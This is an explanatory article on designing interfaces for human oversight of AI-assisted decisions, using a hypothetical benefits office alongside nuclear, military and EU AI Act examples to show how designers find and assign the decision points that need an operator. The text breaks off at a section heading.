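# Interface design for AI-assisted decisions: finding the decision points that need an operator's attention

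## The operator, the AI system and the interface

Interface design for AI-assisted decisions is a branch of human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. It covers settings in which an AI system recommends or makes decisions while a person, the operator, supervises it and can accept, change or stop what it does. Operators work in control rooms, hospitals and military command posts. Since the spread of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, they also work at ordinary desks. The interface consists of the displays, alerts, prompts and controls through which operators see the system and act on it.

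Organisations usually put an operator beside an AI system as a safeguard, but this safeguard can be much weaker than it looks. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes several cases. In one, Polish employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The display also made it hard to judge whether a category fitted the job seeker.

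In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends a decision on each of 1,000 claims a day, and one clerk supervises it. Twenty of each day's recommendations are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Nevada has a similar system for unemployment benefit appeals. *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025) describes software that compares a hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then sends a recommended decision to an appeals referee, who verifies it. The ruling needs the referee's sign-off. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents, according to The Nevada Independent. The agency says it has fixed both faults. Disappointing accuracy delayed the rollout, which was under way by March 2026, when the Associated Press reported on it in *Nevada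 to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (Arab Times, 2026).

### Four stages of a decision

Designing the interface requires a more detailed description of the work than "the AI recommends and the clerk decides". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For a benefit claim, the first stage is collecting the application, pay records and bank statements. The second is comparing the declared income with the records, which a person or a system may do. The third is choosing whether to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence, and the fourth is issuing the payment or sending the letter.

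Designers can automate each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. One office might let software gather every document and leave the rest to the clerk. Another might have the clerk type in the figures and let software do everything afterwards. Both processes are "partly automated", but the two clerks do almost entirely different work. Early stages also affect later ones. If software has already selected four documents as relevant, the clerk decides whether to pay or refuse based on a selection that nobody reviewed.

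Endsley and Kiris (1995) divide automation into five levels, which MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises in a review of automation in aviation. At the first level, the person does everything. At the second, the system makes suggestions, and the person decides and acts. At the third, the system decides, but acts only once the person agrees. At the fourth, the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes the action. At the fifth, the person has no part. The difference between the third and fourth levels matters a great deal because an operator who does nothing blocks the action at the third level but allows it at the fourth.

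Researchers dispute how well such models predict what operators do. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe behaviour in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. They want research to move beyond constrained, artificial tasks. The stages and levels are safest used to describe what a design does, since they give little basis for predicting how well the clerk will do.

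A decision point is a moment in a process when more than one action is possible and the choice affects the outcome. Handling a single claim involves several, such as deciding which records to request, whether a mismatch in income is fraud or a typing error, and whether to pay. Many of these pass without anyone noticing that a choice was made. The interface determines which of these decisions the operator can influence, and how. An operator is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed without the operator's decision, and *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless the operator intervenes.

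Some people use these labels differently. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund of the US Air Force describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer triages, prioritises and recommends. By the definitions above, that person is in the loop. The quickest way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the operator leaves the room.

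### What automation leaves to the operator

To decide well at a decision point, a person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on. Military aviation already used the term when the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The clerk sees that two income figures differ, understands that one dates from before the claimant lost a job, and foresees that a refusal would leave next month's rent unpaid. Someone who works on a claim from the first document builds this awareness along the way, while someone who first sees the claim at the last stage has to build it then.

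Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of why that is hard. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The operator must now watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

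Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the system may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because how readily people recall something depends on how often they use it, and this kind of knowledge develops only through practice with feedback. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noticed that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. The first generation of supervisors had also once run the plants by hand, experience their successors would lack.

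Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory work by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that operators must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than they do. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

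Some of Bainbridge's argument applies to control rooms but not to benefits offices. A clerk can take time over a claim without risking an explosion, and can telephone the claimant for information that the AI system lacked, so the clerk's task is hard but not impossible. The point about practice applies almost unchanged. If the system settles all the ordinary claims, the clerk sees only the odd ones and loses the daily contact with ordinary claims that makes an odd one recognisable. Bainbridge's paper draws on scattered studies and has no experiment of its own, but it has lasted. A follow-up three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. One of them becomes stronger as AI improves, because the most successful systems, which rarely need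 a person, may need the most spending on training that person.

### Automation bias, trust and reliance

Bainbridge's operator misses things through lack of practice or attention. People also make mistakes because they rely on the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes in full the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation.

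*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns prescribers of errors, found that the software could both help and harm. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without it, apparently because they took the lack of a warning to mean they didn't need to check. An accurate system helps in far more cases than it harms. In the claims office, it would help with 980 claims a day and do harm in 20, so average results could improve even if a clerk caught hardly any of those 20.

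Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The error rate of 12 in 40 is far above the office's 2%, but the office's operators may still miss errors because, on Bainbridge's account, people watch a system less closely the longer it has worked acceptably.

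A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), found automation bias in both novices and experts, and errors that training alone does not prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. Designers have some control over the extra work. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with four fields, the interface makes it harder to disagree with the system than to agree.

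An operator's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, and trust usually guides it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground (over-reliance), while some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them (under-reliance). Workload and time pressure also affect reliance, whatever the person's attitude. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many employees passed debt notices without proper review, partly because, as the EDPS recounts, performance targets rewarded volume. These employees may not have trusted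 the system at all, even though they relied on it. Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how closely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. A clerk who believes that the system is right 98% of the time is calibrated on average. But if the clerk is 98% confident both about a simple claim and about one with three employers and a missing payslip, the clerk's trust has poor resolution, and the clerk will need better resolution to find the 20.

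### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

Suppose the office adds software that flags doubtful recommendations. Each claim then has one of four outcomes. A wrong recommendation counts as a hit if the software flags it and a miss if it doesn't. A right recommendation counts as a false alarm if the software flags it and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

Say the software flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. On an ordinary day it produces 16 hits and 4 misses among the 20 wrong recommendations, and 98 false alarms among the 980 right ones. The clerk receives 114 flags, of which 16, or 14%, point to a real error. That is a low figure for software that sounds decent, and the cause is the base rate: how often the event occurs among all cases, here 2%. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of flags that are real is

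*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the AI system improves until only 2 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and the flagging software stays the same, the clerk still gets about 101 flags a day, but fewer than 2% of them mark real errors. Each flag is therefore less informative than before. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The flag's hit rate also differs from the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the operator stops. If the clerk recognises 12 of the 16 flagged errors, the catch rate is 12 out of 20 wrong outputs, or 60%. Clerks also produce false alarms when they overturn a correct recommendation.

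### Three interfaces for the same clerk

The office can connect the clerk and the AI system in at least three ways. The system, the claims and the clerk are the same in each. The figures are based on an eight-hour day without breaks and the flagging software just described.

| Interface | Where the clerk decides | If the clerk does nothing | Time per claim | Errors within the clerk's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
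| Approve every claim | At all 1,000 claims | Every claim waits | 29 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Review flagged claims | At 114 claims | 114 wait, 886 go through | About 4 minutes | 16 of 20 |
| Watch and interrupt | Wherever the clerk steps in | Every claim goes through | 29 seconds, to follow them all | 20 of 20, if noticed in time |

A clerk who must approve every claim is fully in the loop but may still miss errors, because only one recommendation in 50 is wrong and scrutiny tends to decline as approvals mount up (approval fatigue). The clerk can also add errors: mistakenly overturning just 2% of the right recommendations creates about 20 new errors per 1,000 claims, enough to cancel the benefit of catching every wrong one. Where operators rely heavily on the recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is in effect deciding alone, and to add effective oversight.

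Reviewing flagged claims gives the clerk time to open the file and make a telephone call. But four errors a day now go through without the clerk seeing them, however diligent the clerk is. Part of the clerk's authority has moved to whoever set the rule for flags. The office also cannot assume that an AI system will hand over the cases it handles badly. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a person when income records contradict the declared income. It also points out that a system may continue even when its uncertainty is high, particularly if it lacks an explicit mechanism for handing over.

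With the third interface the clerk is on the loop, watching decisions scroll past with a button to stop any of them. The screen doesn't mark decision points, so the clerk has to notice them. Errors arrive on average 24 minutes apart, too rarely to hold the clerk's attention, which Bainbridge says lasts half an hour. The advantage is that no claimant waits for a clerk, but the interface is a reasonable choice only where the office can easily undo a mistake.

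The office could also combine the designs, letting payments go through while the clerk monitors them and holding refusals until the clerk approves them, if it judges that a wrong payment is easier to correct than a missed month's rent. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals, the clerk has 2.4 minutes for each, before subtracting the time spent monitoring payments.

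## Finding decision points before a system is used

Designers look for all of a system's decision points before it runs, then choose the ones that need a person. If an office lets payments through but holds refusals for a clerk, someone there has already noticed that paying and refusing a claim are different decisions that go wrong in different ways. Other decisions are easier to miss, such as which records the software requests.

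### Listing the decisions

Designers have several established methods for listing decision points. The four below start from different material (a person's goals, past incidents, the reasoning within a single decision, and possible accidents), so each reveals decisions that the others miss.

Goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed, identifies what people in a job need to know to have situation awareness. An analyst interviews several experienced people, often for hours, beginning with the main goal of the job. The analyst breaks this goal into subgoals, asks which decisions each subgoal involves, and writes each decision as a question. Under each question, the analyst lists what the person must perceive, understand and predict. For a claims clerk, one subgoal might be to establish the claimant's income, and one question might be "Which of these two figures is current?" The clerk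 needs to see the date of each record, understand whether the claimant has changed jobs, and predict next month's earnings. Other experts then correct the draft analysis.

The analyst asks about goals rather than existing screens. If a clerk says "I check the second tab", the analyst asks what the clerk hopes to find there. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared where the camera pointed and had little interest in steering the aircraft, so designers concentrated on interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. An analyst who started from the old controls would have listed many steering decisions that did not matter to the mission.

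The output is a hierarchy of goals, questions and facts. It has no timeline, so it doesn't show which decisions come up at the same time or how long each can wait. It also contains only what experts can put into words.

Experts often can't say what they know until they talk about a particular case. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method after studying commanders at fires. The analyst asks an experienced person to recall a difficult incident in which their decisions made a difference, and the two go through it several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. They then build a timeline together and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the analyst asks what the expert saw, what it brought to mind, and what other choices would have been reasonable. They finish with hypothetical questions,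 such as where a beginner would have gone wrong.

Klein met a fire commander who claimed never to make decisions. Such commanders recognised the kind of fire and acted without comparing options. The analyst therefore marks a decision point wherever a reasonable alternative existed, even if the expert never considered it. Designers can easily automate these decisions without noticing, because nobody doing the job would think to list them. For example, a senior clerk might recall seeing a claim with three payslips for the same round sum, then learning by telephone that the employer had closed a year earlier. The clerk had to decide whether the payslips looked too neat, a decision that no procedure lists.

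The method produces a timeline of decision points and the cues the expert used at each. But people remember incidents as neater than they were once they know the outcome, and a few memorable incidents don't represent the caseload. Staff at an office installing its first AI system also have no experience of how that system fails, although analysts can interview people at offices that already have a similar one.

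Analysts can use the decision ladder, a diagram by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, to see where software could enter a particular decision. They start with interviews or recordings of people making that decision. The left side of the ladder goes up from noticing that something needs attention, through collecting observations, to identifying what state the system is in. At the top, the person considers what that state means for their goals and chooses what to aim for. The right side goes down from choosing a task, through planning the steps, to carrying them out. Experts seldom go through every step. An operator who recognises a pattern may go straight from the observations to a familiar procedure, and the analyst draws these shortcuts too.

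Suppose a claimant's December income is higher than declared. A new clerk collects more payslips, works out whether the cause is a new job, a typing error or concealment, and weighs the options. An experienced clerk recognises a Christmas bonus and goes straight to "pay". If software instead presents the case as "probable fraud", the clerk starts near the top of the ladder without making any of the observations. The diagram shows the designer which steps the software has taken over, so the designer can put the payslip back on the screen. But the analyst must already know which decision to draw, and the diagram doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do.

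The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, at MIT. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. In the claims office, managers set rules for the AI system, the system issues payments and letters, the clerk can stop or reverse them, and claimants call to complain.

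For each control action in the drawing, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when the situation requires it;
- the controller gives it when it causes harm;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller ends it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, they work out why a controller might act in that way. Often the reason is that it has a false picture of the process. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators ended a control action too soon when they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant through a stuck valve. One reason was that an indicator light showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

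In the office, a refusal is unsafe if it goes to an eligible claimant or if it goes out the day before a missing payslip arrives. The analysts would also consider the instruction "suspend the system". If a faulty data feed doubles everyone's recorded income, the office will send hundreds of wrong refusals unless someone gives that instruction. A list of the steps in handling a claim would not include it, because it isn't part of handling any individual claim.

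STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them, and the constraints that would prevent them. The list can be very long, and it has no probabilities for ranking the items. Analysts also find only the actions that are in their diagram. STPA doesn't show what makes a decision hard for a person, which interviews are good at revealing. An office with little time might run STPA on its five or six main control actions and then interview a few senior clerks about difficult cases.

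### Choosing the points that need a person

The methods can produce dozens of decision points, far more than a clerk can attend to. Five criteria help narrow them down: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is, whether the clerk has information that the system can't get, and who has the legal authority to decide.

Legal authority comes first because it can determine by itself whether a person must decide. If only an official may refuse a claim, an official must make that decision, however good the software is. Designers need to weigh the other criteria against each other. Severity is a reason to involve a person, but they give some of the most severe decisions to machines because a person would be too slow.

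Nuclear engineers have made this choice formally for decades. NUREG-0711, the guide that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review the human side of plant designs, lists reasons for assigning a function to people or to automation. The NRC accepts automation for tasks that require a very fast response, repeated action or very precise control. Functions that need human knowledge and judgment should go to people. The guide also gives two reasons for involving people that don't depend on who is better at the task. Involvement keeps them aware of the situation in case they have to take over, and it prevents boredom. Both address Bainbridge's concern about operators who only watch.

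Reviewers must also look at the whole job, because assignments that make sense individually may together give one person duties that interfere with each other. The job includes monitoring the automatic functions, detecting when they fail and taking over. These duties are easy to forget because designers count those functions as automated.

Time is the easiest criterion to check with arithmetic. For important actions, the NRC has applicants compare the time available with the time operators need, plus a margin. Applicants can estimate the time needed from interviews, mock-ups, operating experience or software models of human behaviour. The estimate must include time for diagnosing the problem and choosing a response, as well as time at the controls.

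Suppose a proper check of a refusal in the claims office takes five minutes, plus a one-minute margin. The system recommends 200 refusals a day, so the checks need 20 hours, but one clerk has only eight. The office can employ three clerks, or check only the riskiest refusals, which requires a rule that picks them out while the system runs. Unlike a reactor designer, who can't slow down an accident, an office can also often create time at a decision point by holding the result, in this case by posting letters a day later.

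A check is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss that each catch prevents, *w* the share of right recommendations that the clerk mistakenly overturns, *M* the harm from each of those, and *k* the cost of the clerk's time. The average benefit of checking one case is

*bcL* − (1 − *b*)*wM* − *k*.

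Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong, and that a clerk who checks them catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overturns 2% of the right ones. Each check takes six minutes of the clerk's time, which costs 2.50 euros. Wrongly refusing a month's benefit does 800 euros of harm, and a wrong payment costs 100 euros after the office recovers most of it. Checking a refusal then gains about 5 euros on average, while checking a payment loses about 17, mainly because the clerk sometimes blocks a payment that was right. Even if the clerk never did that, checking a payment would cost more than it saved. These figures are invented, but the same asymmetry arises wherever errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other.

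The table applies the criteria to five decisions, assuming that the office's rules reserve refusals and fraud inquiries for an official.

| Decision point | Severity | Reversibility | Time available | What only the clerk can know | Legal authority | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to request | Low for one claim, high if a type of record is always missing | Easy, once someone notices | Days | Little | System or official | System, with the clerk sampling its choices |
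| Whether a mismatch is fraud | High | Hard, since suspicion lasts | Days | The claimant's explanation | Official | Clerk in the loop |
| Pay | Usually low | Usually possible | Hours | Little | System or official | System, with the clerk on the loop |
| Refuse | High | Partial, since back pay may come after the rent is due | A day, if the office holds letters | The claimant's circumstances | Official | Clerk in the loop |
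| Suspend the system | High, since it affects every claim | Easy to restart | Minutes | A sudden rush of complaints | Any clerk | Clerk, plus an automatic limit on refusals per hour |

The entry for payments is the most debatable. Recovering money can do serious harm if the office does it badly, as Robodebt showed, and in that case "usually possible" is too optimistic. The last row lists both a person and a machine because the clerk may hear about a fault before any software detects it, but may also be away when it happens.

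Governments and AI developers have arrived at similar criteria for AI agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, the tenth principle, on human oversight, calls for structured human decisions at defined intervention points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The report also quotes guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user sets. A developer can list irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, before anyone uses the agent, but someone or something has to recognise outlier behaviour while the agent runs.

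The person's role can also vary between decision points. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand back control so that the person can change the details or add information. Handing back control suits decisions where the person knows something the agent doesn't, because a yes-or-no question gives them no way to pass it on.

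The same principle would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works well for frequent actions with small consequences, but less well for rare, irreversible ones, because a record without mistakes can still leave too much risk. If an agent has made 300 deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. An office that would not accept one wrong deletion in 100 needs a much longer record, made up of cases like those the agent will handle.

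### A map of command decisions

The US Air Force has applied this kind of analysis to military command. Its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage maps more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out where automation fits. The team that developed the model also works on the Air Force's battle management system. Its director, Colonel Ohlund, told SIGNAL Media that the model sets out which tasks and decisions the computer will do or support, which stay with people, and which the two share.

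One function in the model, "perceive actionable entity", determines which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking a target or resupplying a unit. Another, "match effectors", selects the best weapon system for a target. The team gives software companies the model, the requirements and the expected outputs, and lets them design everything in between. The Air Force has tested such software in a series of experiments called DASH. The map also records what crews can do now, so experimenters have a baseline for measuring new tools.

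A map like this lets people discuss the division of work before anyone builds the software. Ohlund expects it to help senior leaders see where to limit the machines for moral and ethical reasons. But what they can see depends on how finely the map divides the work. If the Air Force assigned "perceive actionable entity" to a machine as a single item, it would hand over three judgments together: whether an action is possible, which is largely a question of range, fuel and weapons; whether it is permissible, which depends on law and the rules of engagement; and whether it is desirable, which depends on what the commander wants to achieve. A decision ladder for that function would separate the three judgments.

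Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that runs the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. But the machine may already have ranked the targets and left out some plans at earlier decision points. Neither officer explains what determines which decision points go to a person, so outsiders can't check the assignments against criteria such as reversibility. The work is also at an early stage. Ohlund says the team has just started on generating courses of action, which is a small part of the larger system.

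### Points that rules fix in advance

Regulators and governments already require a person at some decision points, so designers do not choose those. The rules differ in how precisely they identify these decisions.

US nuclear regulation is the most precise of the three sets of rules. Under NUREG-0711, an applicant for a reactor licence must list the plant's "important human actions", which it identifies in two ways. It uses a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how accidents could develop and how much human error would contribute to them. It also lists every action that the accident analyses in its licence application assume an operator will perform. These actions count as important even if they have little effect on the estimated risk. The same applies to actions that back up the digital control system in case a single fault disables several parts of it at once.

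The applicant then has to show how the interface, procedures, training and division of work support each important action. When applicants show that operators can carry out an action in time during an accident, the NRC lets them assume only the alarms, controls and displays that would still work in that accident. Designers elsewhere could copy this condition.

The idea of a credited action is also useful outside nuclear plants. If a benefits office tells its auditors that a clerk catches wrong refusals, its safety argument relies on the clerk in the same way. The office should be able to show that the clerk has the time, information and authority to catch them. The Polish employment offices could not have shown this, because their advisers had heavy caseloads and some managers forbade overrides.

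Newer reactors may need fewer such actions. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes a rule for advanced reactors that the commission finalised in 2026. The rule distinguishes plants that need operators to help control an accident from plants that can do so without them, and the depth of the human factors work depends partly on which kind a plant is. The commission's staff are also updating their guidance on changes to important human actions.

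The European Union's AI Act is broader and less specific. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

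The operator must have these abilities, but the law mostly leaves open where to use them. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law may waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

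*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the claims office, for example, the provider can warn clerks about the bias in the manual, but the office decides whether each clerk handles 60 refusals a day or 200.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a claims office in the EU would fall under the earlier date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)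 explains that these dates do not depend on when technical standards appear, so companies should not count on a further delay. A system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The 2012 version, which Puscas quotes, also required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

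"Appropriate" allows a person to decide long before the weapon fires. Puscas describes three practical forms of control that governments have discussed at the UN: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it may operate; and human supervision during use. The first two put the important decision points in the planning stage. The interface matters most when those limits fail, or when conditions change and the plan's assumptions no longer hold.

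Leaving the decision to fire to a person also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Puscas, an overly complex display led them to believe that the plane was descending towards the ship when it was moving away. The navy had identified the right decision point and had a person making the decision, but that person couldn't clearly see one of the facts it depended on. A goal-directed task analysis is meant to identify such facts.

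US policy was changing during 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine only if someone has decided which decisions are critical, and the Pentagon's statement did not list them. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the directive's wording may have changed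 since. The directive's scope is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Decisions that nobody planned for

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, in manuals and diagrams, from work as people actually do it. This distinction raises a serious objection to everything above, because analysts can list only the decisions they or their experts can think of, while organisations keep an operator largely for situations nobody foresaw. The list may therefore be most complete for ordinary cases, where the operator matters least. The objection is even stronger for AI agents. A claims process has roughly the same steps every day, but an agent makes a new plan for each task, so there may be no fixed process to analyse.

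The objection is weaker against some methods than others. A critical decision interview covers a real event, usually one that departed from the plan. STPA starts from losses, and analysts can see that a wrong refusal is harmful without predicting every cause of one. They can also list an agent's powers, such as sending money, deleting files or contacting people, even if they can't predict when it will use them. This is why a trigger such as "irreversible actions" works for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

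Analysts can also revisit the work itself. The NRC expects applicants to keep the analysis of functions up to date until the plant closes. Applicants who modify a control room must examine the changes operators have made themselves, such as notes and memory aids, because these suggest the old design did not fully meet operators' needs. A sticky note on a clerk's monitor that says "ignore the income flag for seasonal workers" marks a decision point the designers missed. Puscas likewise describes human-centred design as a repeated cycle of building and evaluating, partly because people may use a system in ways its designers didn't expect.

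For decisions that no one foresaw, designers can provide general controls. Article 14 requires that operators be able to override any output and stop the system, and neither ability depends on anyone having predicted the situation. But a general control is useful only if the operator realises when to use it. Designers can therefore also use the analysis to list the assumptions that the system relies on, and show the operator whether each still holds. If the claims system assumes that payroll data is less than a month old, the screen can show the date of the latest data. A clerk who sees that it's from last spring then has a reason to stop the refusals, even if no one planned for the feed to fail.

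## Choosing at run time which cases go to a person

An office that holds refusals for a clerk to check may still get 200 a day, more than the clerk has time for. It then needs a way to choose individual cases while the system runs. Sending a case to a person instead of letting the AI system settle it is called referral, or deferral in machine-learning research. The basic rule for choosing cases takes one line of arithmetic, but the numbers it needs are hard to get.

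### The referral rule

The test for checking a whole type of decision used an average error rate, but the risk differs from claim to claim. Let *p* be the chance that the AI system's answer in a single case is wrong. As before, *c* is the catch rate, *L* the loss that a catch prevents and *k* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the clerk stops a share *c* of the errors, so the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, and the office pays *k*. The office should therefore refer the case when

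*pcL* > *k*.

Unlike the earlier test, this rule has no term for right answers that the clerk mistakenly overturns. It assumes that reviewers never do this.

Suppose the office handles a larger benefit, for which a wrong decision costs 5,000 euros and a review costs 20 euros. As before, 20 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The table uses two catch rates, 0.6 from the earlier examples and 0.136 from research on repeated approval requests.

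| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Loss avoided | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 0.6 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 0.136 | 13,600 | 20,000 | −6,400 |
| Riskiest 100 | 15 | 0.6 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 43,000 |
| Riskiest 100 | 15 | 0.136 | 10,200 | 2,000 | 8,200 |
| The other 900 | 5 | 0.6 | 15,000 | 18,000 | −3,000 |

Reviewing every claim saves money if clerks are attentive and loses money if they aren't. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 saves money in both cases, provided the office can identify 100 claims that contain 15 of the 20 errors. Dividing the rule by *cL* gives the lowest risk at which a review is worthwhile, *k*/(*cL*). This threshold is 0.67% at the higher catch rate and 2.9% at the lower one. The average claim has a 2% chance of error, which is between the two thresholds.

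The assumption about overturned answers has a large effect. If clerks overturn 2% of right recommendations, as in the earlier examples, and each of these mistakes also costs 5,000 euros, reviewing all 1,000 claims adds 98,000 euros in losses and leaves the office 58,000 euros worse off overall. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 still gains 34,500 euros, because the clerks see just 85 right recommendations. The lowest risk at which a review is worthwhile rises from 0.67% to 3.9%. So an office can't set its threshold without knowing how often its clerks overturn right answers, even if it knows the catch rate exactly.

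### Chow's reject rule

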